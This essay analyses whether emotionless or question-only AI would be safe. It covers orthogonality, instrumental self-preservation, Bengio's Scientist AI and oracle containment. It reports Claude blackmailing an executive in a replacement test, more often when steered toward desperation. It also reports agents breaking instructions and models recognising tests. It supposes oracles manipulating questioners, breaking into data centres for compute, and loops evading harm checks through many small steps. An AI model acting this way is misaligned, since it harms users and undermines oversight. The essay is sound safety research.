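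Self-preservation looks like an exception, because both agents would have reason to protect themselves. Bostrom argues that agents that don't value survival for its own sake will often try to survive anyway, since they can't achieve much if they no longer exist. Suppose the counter sets the importance of its battery equal to the total importance of the boxes it has left. With six boxes left, the battery's importance is 60, and its alarm reaches 3 when 20 steps of charge remain. After the last box, the battery's importance is zero and the counter lets it run down, whereas an animal would still want to live.

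Something like fear of being switched off could therefore be common among agents with completely different final goals. This is part of why people worry about the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that if agents with most final goals tend to seek power, then before releasing an agent, however intelligent, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power.

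### If emotion needs a vulnerable body

Premise 3 is more plausible if emotion has to depend on bodily needs, as Solms and Damasio think feeling does, because every agent with emotion would then want to survive. That would rule out some goals, such as wanting only paperclips or wanting only to be switched off, but an agent could still have almost any goal alongside survival. Tying emotion to bodily needs would also make premise 2 harder to defend, because the paperclip counter sets priorities without valuing its own survival for its own sake.

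*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to living things' need to maintain themselves. They evolved internal checks that reject a bad action before it kills them, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry. Language models don't maintain themselves in this way, so Heylighen thinks they have no drive to survive or dominate, yet he considers them remarkably intelligent. If he is right on both points, intelligence doesn't require bodily values, and this version of the argument fails.

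Heylighen nevertheless thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because an intelligent system needs values to determine what is relevant. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions. No computer could score them all. A language model avoids the problem by choosing plausible continuations, and the values of the people who wrote its training text affect what is plausible. He argues that a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from hurricanes to nesting birds, and would never finish.

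This is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but it doesn't show that the agent needs human values to do so. Chess programs beat the best human players while valuing only the result of the game, because they estimate well which positions are promising. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts tend to work for only one type of problem. But broad knowledge can also narrow a search. An agent that knows how often hurricanes occur and how quickly wire rusts can decide which obstacles to ignore, whether or not it cares about people. It can also know what people value without sharing those values, as con artists do.

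Heylighen also overstates his case when he says unethical continuations are so improbable that a language model won't produce them. Claude sometimes blackmailed an executive even without steering. Human writing contains plenty of blackmail, and in some situations it is a plausible continuation.

### Motives learned from human text

If a system learns emotion from people, it may learn some of their goals too. Bostrom suggested that a digital copy of a human brain might similarly inherit the motives of the person copied, but he warned that the copying, or later improvements to the copy, could corrupt them.

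Language models inherit from humans in a looser sense, since they play the assistant by drawing on what they learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that later training may have adapted the emotion-related machinery a model learned in pretraining to guide the assistant. So today's models probably start closer to human motives than to a goal like counting sand.

Models inherit motives from human text because of how companies currently train them, and this doesn't limit what goals other minds could have. A system that learned entirely by playing games against itself would have no human text to inherit motives from. Human motives also vary a lot. The training text describes embezzlers as well as devoted nurses, and later training affects which of them a model resembles.

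Training on human text may limit where a model's goals can end up. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if there is one true morality that every intelligent agent must come to follow. Häggström also considers a middle case with a limited number of stable goals, in which developers would have to start the agent close enough to a good one. Perhaps models trained on human text are like this and keep returning to a few humanlike characters. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model towards many different goals, then continue training them all in the same way and see whether their goals converge. Even if they did, this would show a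 limit only for that family of models.

### Would an intelligent agent reject a bad goal?

Another objection relies on reasoning instead of emotion. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is realistic and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think the first is about general intelligence, of the kind people have, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

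Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why it couldn't then also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a system that greatly exceeds people in every domain should be able to do the same.

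But their examples of reflection involve a person who already has another goal. An adult may let a child win at chess so that the child enjoys the game, and a general may give up a battle to win the war. If the Go program's only goal is to win, it's unclear what would lead it to put something else first.

Häggström makes a similar point in reply. A paperclip maximiser could consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead, but it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep its goal. It would agree to change if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it for refusing and promised to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return for agreeing. Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like this.

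Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on them. In a short summary of the article, Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants their team to win. If that goal changed, the player might join the other side, which would be bad by the standard of their current goal.

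Both replies would be hard to defend if moral truths motivated everyone who understood them. Häggström thinks three things would have to be true for this to protect us: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act. Even then, we would be safe only if morality didn't recommend human extinction. Dung doubts that the usual philosophical version of the third claim helps. On that view, someone who says that killing is wrong but feels no motivation not to kill isn't making a sincere moral judgement. Because this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, a machine could still say that killing is wrong and kill people anyway.

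Dung also suggests that a successful objection to the thesis would have to show that an agent needs specific final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The argument from emotion would meet this standard if, for example, only agents that cared about people could learn to recover from failure. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. As long as rewards aren't too rare, training can make a system good at earning almost any kind, including points for going round in circles in a video game. Dung leaves open whether this holds for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. Evidence from current language models can't settle that question, because they got their broad abilities and their humanlike values from the same text.

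Müller and Cannon may be closer to right about those models than about a paperclip maximiser. A model with many values can use some to criticise others. The coding agents already put learned values ahead of assigned ones, breaking their instructions more often when those instructions conflicted with security or privacy.

### The same goal with different conduct

Steering Claude to be more desperate made it blackmail much more often, and steering it to be calmer prevented the blackmail, although the scenario, the assigned goal and the model's training were the same each time. An agent's assigned goal and capabilities therefore aren't enough to predict what it will do.

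Suppose the paperclip counter's threshold for switching rises from 3 to 6. A box worth 10 points scores only 5 when there are two steps left, so the agent doesn't switch until there is one step left, which is too late for a two-step job. Its goal and its ability to count are unchanged, but it now loses any box that can't wait until the current job is finished. Someone could reasonably call this a loss of capability, but that is a less natural description of the blackmail, where the state changed which methods Claude was willing to use.

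Steering may have changed Claude's actual goals, perhaps by making it care more about not being replaced. The experiment held only the assigned goal fixed, so it can't rule this out. But if it did, the assigned goal was an even worse guide to Claude's behaviour.

Neither explanation conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Intelligence and goals can vary independently without together determining everything else about a system, just as a person's height and income don't determine how they vote.

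The results matter more for forecasting. Bostrom suggests predicting an agent's behaviour from the goals its designers gave it, the motives it inherited, and the subgoals that would be useful for almost any goal. Forecasters should also consider which internal states the agent is likely to be in when it acts. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 1% of tasks that go well and on 30% of tasks where it fails repeatedly. If 50 of its next 1,000 tasks involve repeated failure, it will misbehave about 25 times. Developers who had tested it only on tasks that went well would expect 10.

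## Whether an AI without emotion would only answer questions

If intelligence can go with almost any goal, the safest advanced AI might be one that has no goals and only answers questions. Researchers who have tried to design such systems relied on something other than a lack of emotion to keep them from acting, though a machine without emotion might seem to have no goals because nothing would matter to it.

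### Oracles and tools

An oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) allows for an oracle that is far more intelligent than people and has its own goals, so much of the paper is about containing it. Its designers could restrict its output to text, limit what it knows about the outside world, or erase its memory after each question so that it can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next. They could also try to give it a goal that it can fulfil just by answering. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

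An answer affects the world once someone acts on it, so an oracle that prefers some outcome can pursue it by choosing what to tell people. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) propose two remedies in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. In one, the oracle earns a reward only when a machine erases its answer before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by influencing the reader. In the other, it picks from a short list of possible answers. A choice among 1,024 answers carries only 10 bits of information, which leaves little room for persuasion.

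Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted AI to recommend actions without carrying them out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished a "tool" AI, which works out the best action and explains it to a person, from an "agent" AI, which works out the best action and carries it out. One of his examples, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" to maximise. *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two ways to do it, killing everyone or curing all diseases. An agent might kill everyone, but a person who read both plans in a tool's list would choose to cure diseases.

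This safeguard depends on the reader recognising a bad plan, which is easy when each plan is one line long but much harder when a plan has 10,000 steps and the summary leaves out a side effect of step 6,000. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's response for the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, treats the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle", which would make it a version of an idea that researchers already knew to be difficult.

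### Training only to predict

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep AI from forming goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no preferences and could affect the world only through the probabilities it returns. It would also start afresh with every question, so it would have no lasting state in which to keep a goal.

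Their definition of a preference doesn't mention emotion. Under that definition, a program that classifies photos as accurately as it can has no preference, but a program that gives dogs twice as much weight as cats has one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design further and add a mathematical argument for its safety. It has three main features:

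- Labelled text: software marks most of the training text as things that people said. The predictor learns that someone wrote "the bridge is safe", and has to estimate whether the bridge really is safe as one possible explanation of why they wrote it. Human desires in the text become something to explain instead of something to imitate.
- Training without consequences: the predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Nothing in training rewards it for what happens after people use its answers.
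- Separate code for acting: before this code releases an answer, it has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm. If the increase reaches a threshold, the code withholds the answer.

The safety argument is about how rare dangerous predictors are:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. But nobody can calculate either number directly.

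Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor has to block harmful replies from a mental-health chatbot, and serious damage would require it to miss, say, 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 people. If each miss had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors often share a cause. A predictor that underestimated the danger of flattery might miss all 10,000 replies, and the chance of that single flaw could be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if training hardly penalises the harmful errors.

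*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse, one-off errors that don't serve a hidden goal, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. So far, there is only a list of requirements for the software that labels the text.

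### The argument that nothing would matter

None of these designs is meant to remove emotion. According to the inertness argument, removing it would be enough to make an AI that only answers questions. Animals treat things as good or bad because they have affect, but a system can know a great deal about the world without doing so. A system without affect might notice that someone was about to turn it off, and might know how to prevent this, but it would have no more reason to prevent it than to allow it. It would answer a question because its designers had built it to, then stop because it would have no reason to do anything more.

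This argument combines Hume's view that knowledge alone doesn't motivate with the claim that only affect can supply a goal. LawZero accepts something like Hume's view, since its design principle is that understanding can be "disentangled from preference", but it doesn't need the claim about affect.

The closest human parallel is auto-activation deficit, in which people respond to prompts but rarely begin anything themselves. These patients aren't good evidence for the argument, because the grip experiment suggests that they keep some affect but lose its connection to action. They could also still pursue a goal that the experimenters gave them. Another difference is that the effect of prompting wears off in these patients but not in software.

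The weakest part of the argument is the claim that only affect can supply a goal. A chess program prefers winning to losing because of how it scores positions, and the imaginary paperclip counter cared about boxes only in the sense that it gave each one an importance of 10. If these numbers count as a simple form of affect, then "without affect" just means "without preferences", and the argument is no longer about emotion.

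The experiments on language models don't support the idea that an AI without emotion would be inert either. Qwen kept working on impossible tasks even after Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues moderately reduced its internal signal of failure. They reduced only one state, so a model with no affect-like states might behave differently. Still, if such states kept Qwen working, one would expect reducing one of them to make it give up sooner.

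### Hard questions have subgoals

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a bridge would survive a strong earthquake. The oracle may have to simulate the ground, check the steel and look up similar bridges that collapsed, and it has to decide when it has done enough. A completely inert system couldn't do this, because it would have no reason to run one simulation rather than another.

A defender can reply that these subgoals serve only the current answer and disappear once it is finished. Metareasoning can allocate effort without emotion. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as "the soil would lose its strength", and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. If the system needs outside tools, Bengio and colleagues would let it use them only to reduce the error in its current answer.

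That reply is good as long as every step is a computation, but the rule about tools isn't strict enough by itself. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points and the oracle has a 70% chance of being right. Another hour of simulation would raise this to 75%, a gain of 5 points. Breaking into a data centre and using its computers would raise it to 95%, a gain of 25. If each option takes 1 point of effort, the oracle should choose the break-in, unless its designers have ruled it out or subtracted points for the damage. The rule about tools doesn't prevent this, because the stolen computers would reduce the error. Safety therefore depends on which actions the surrounding code permits and how well it checks them for harm.

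### Someone else can supply the initiative

Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program would ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The program would supply the goal and the growing text would serve as memory, so the whole system would have both even though Scientist AI itself had neither. Developers turned language models into agents in much the same way.

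Their proposed solution is to use another copy of the predictor to check questions and answers for harm. This could block a request for a bioweapon, but a loop can also cause harm through many small steps. Suppose the check blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster (the natural logarithm of its odds) by 0.05 or more, and each of 1,000 answers raises them by 0.01. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which increases a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%.

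Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a limit on the total risk. With a limit of 0.5, the loop would have to stop after 50 such answers. But the limit wouldn't stop a loop that the predictor rated harmless. That loop could run for months, and by then the system would be doing far more than answering questions.

### When an answer changes what happens

Training can also reward an oracle for influencing the world. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a forecast of 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once people have read them, but the logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models would average about 0.20 for the first and 0.06 for the second. Training on what happens after publication would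 therefore favour the forecast that causes a bank run, even if the oracle had nothing like emotion.

The essayist Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an oracle might also manipulate people into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Another problem is that training on human ratings, which many current chatbots have had, can reward answers for pleasing the reader.

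Scientist AI avoids the bank problem by training only on fixed data, so what happens to the bank can't affect the predictor's training. If any of several forecasts would come true because it was made, the separate code picks one using a rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the least harmful forecast. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking the AI what would happen in a world where its answers had no effect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that it is philosophically difficult to see how an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 version avoids some of this difficulty because its predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers.

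The solution works only if developers follow the same rule when they choose which version to keep. Suppose a company trains ten predictors on fixed data, releases them all, and keeps the one whose forecasts prove most accurate. The predictor that caused the bank run has an advantage, even though no training run rewarded it for that. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection, but a company with competitors would be tempted to do it.

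Their formal condition also allows some kinds of steering. In one of their examples, published forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down. A predictor that meets the condition can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, because any pull towards 5 has to come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side of zero. It could still steer the number towards 0, since the pulls towards 0 from the two sides already mirror each other.

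### Would agents outcompete oracles?

Even if a pure oracle is possible, people may not want one. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computations will learn more than one that can't. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* contrasts this with Karnofsky's 2012 view that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". So far, both have been partly right. Early chatbots answered questions and left people to act on the answers, as Karnofsky expected. Developers then put the same kind of model in a loop and sold it as an agent, as Gwern's argument predicts.

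Bengio and colleagues reply that a competitive system can search, use tools and gather information while its predictor remains disinterested, because separate code takes the actions. This answers much of Gwern's objection, but it means the whole system does more than answer questions. LawZero is researching agents built on the predictor. Whether they can compete may depend on how long the safety checks take. If checking an action takes as long as choosing it, an agent that skips the checks can act twice as often.

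### An oracle that needs no interrupts

Simon's theory makes a more precise prediction than the inertness argument. A system that does one thing at a time needs interrupts if some of its goals have deadlines it can't foresee. An oracle that answers questions with no deadlines needs only a queue, however difficult the questions are. If three questions arrive together and each takes two hours, it finishes the last one at hour six whatever the order, and nobody loses anything by waiting. Simon's theory therefore allows for an extremely powerful question answerer with nothing like emotion.

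An oracle without emotion could still have goals. Simon's program for walking to the 1400 block has a goal but no interrupts. An oracle could likewise aim to answer as many questions correctly as possible. If it gets 60% of hard questions and 99% of easy ones right, it would answer 39 more correctly for every 100 hard questions it persuaded people to replace with easy ones. It could persuade them slowly, over many conversations, without dropping one task for another.

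Removing interrupts could make an oracle less safe, because a request to stop is an interrupt. If the oracle reads messages only between questions, it may keep working for hours on a question the user has withdrawn. An engineer could still shut it down from outside, so the system needs some way to respond to a stop request, but that doesn't have to be part of the oracle.

### Three designs with one part missing

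The differences are easier to see if each design lacks only one part. Suppose a city wants an AI to help keep its reservoir from running dry. The AI is three hours into a six-hour analysis when a sensor reports a crack in the dam.

| Design | What happens | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interrupts | The AI reads about the crack three hours late. It then shuts off water to farms to keep the reservoir full. | Dropping a task for something more urgent | Pursuing any goal, including a harmful one |
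| No final goals | The AI reads about the crack immediately. It also shuts off the farms' water, because a program keeps asking for the next step towards a full reservoir. | Acting for ends of its own | Serving any goal that a user or program supplies |
| No loop | The AI answers once and stops. It understates the harm to farms because it prefers a full reservoir. | Acting repeatedly and adjusting to the results | Influencing the people who read the answer |

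The design without interrupts is the only one that lacks emotion in Simon's sense, and it gives the least protection against harmful goals. Leaving out the loop is easy to verify but easy to undo, since a user can add one with a short program. Leaving out final goals would remove any reason for the system to slant its answers, but it is much harder to verify. A system with neither final goals nor a loop would be closest to the one in the inertness argument, and it could still have interrupts.

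### Can anyone check that an AI is emotionless?

"Emotionless" isn't a usable safety property. The word might mean that an AI has no feelings, but nobody has a reliable test for that, and an AI without feelings could still pursue a harmful goal. It might instead mean that the AI has no emotion-like internal states. Researchers could look for these with probes and steering, but the results would be a poor guide to safety. Scientist AI would have to predict what frightened and angry people do, so it would probably contain representations of fear and anger and fail the test, even if it had no preferences. A planner with a dangerous goal might contain no such representations and pass.

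It would be more useful to test for preferences and initiative directly:

- Ask the same question with different stakes. The system could estimate a bridge's chance of collapse after reading, in half the trials, that an estimate above 5% will lead to its own replacement. Replacing the AI doesn't affect the bridge. If the average estimate falls from 8% to 4%, something other than the evidence is influencing the answer.
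- Withdraw the task but keep the loop running. A system without goals of its own should have no reason to continue. If it does continue, researchers should repeat the test with the earlier text removed, because it may only be copying its own record.
- Inspect how developers trained and selected the system. Any score that depends on what happened after people used its answers could reward influence.
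- Look for dangerous versions. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching among those with similar error. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The first two tests can miss a hidden goal if the system recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in the blackmail scenario. Inspecting the training process avoids that problem, but it can only show that nobody rewarded the system for influencing the world. A preference for doing so could still have formed by accident.
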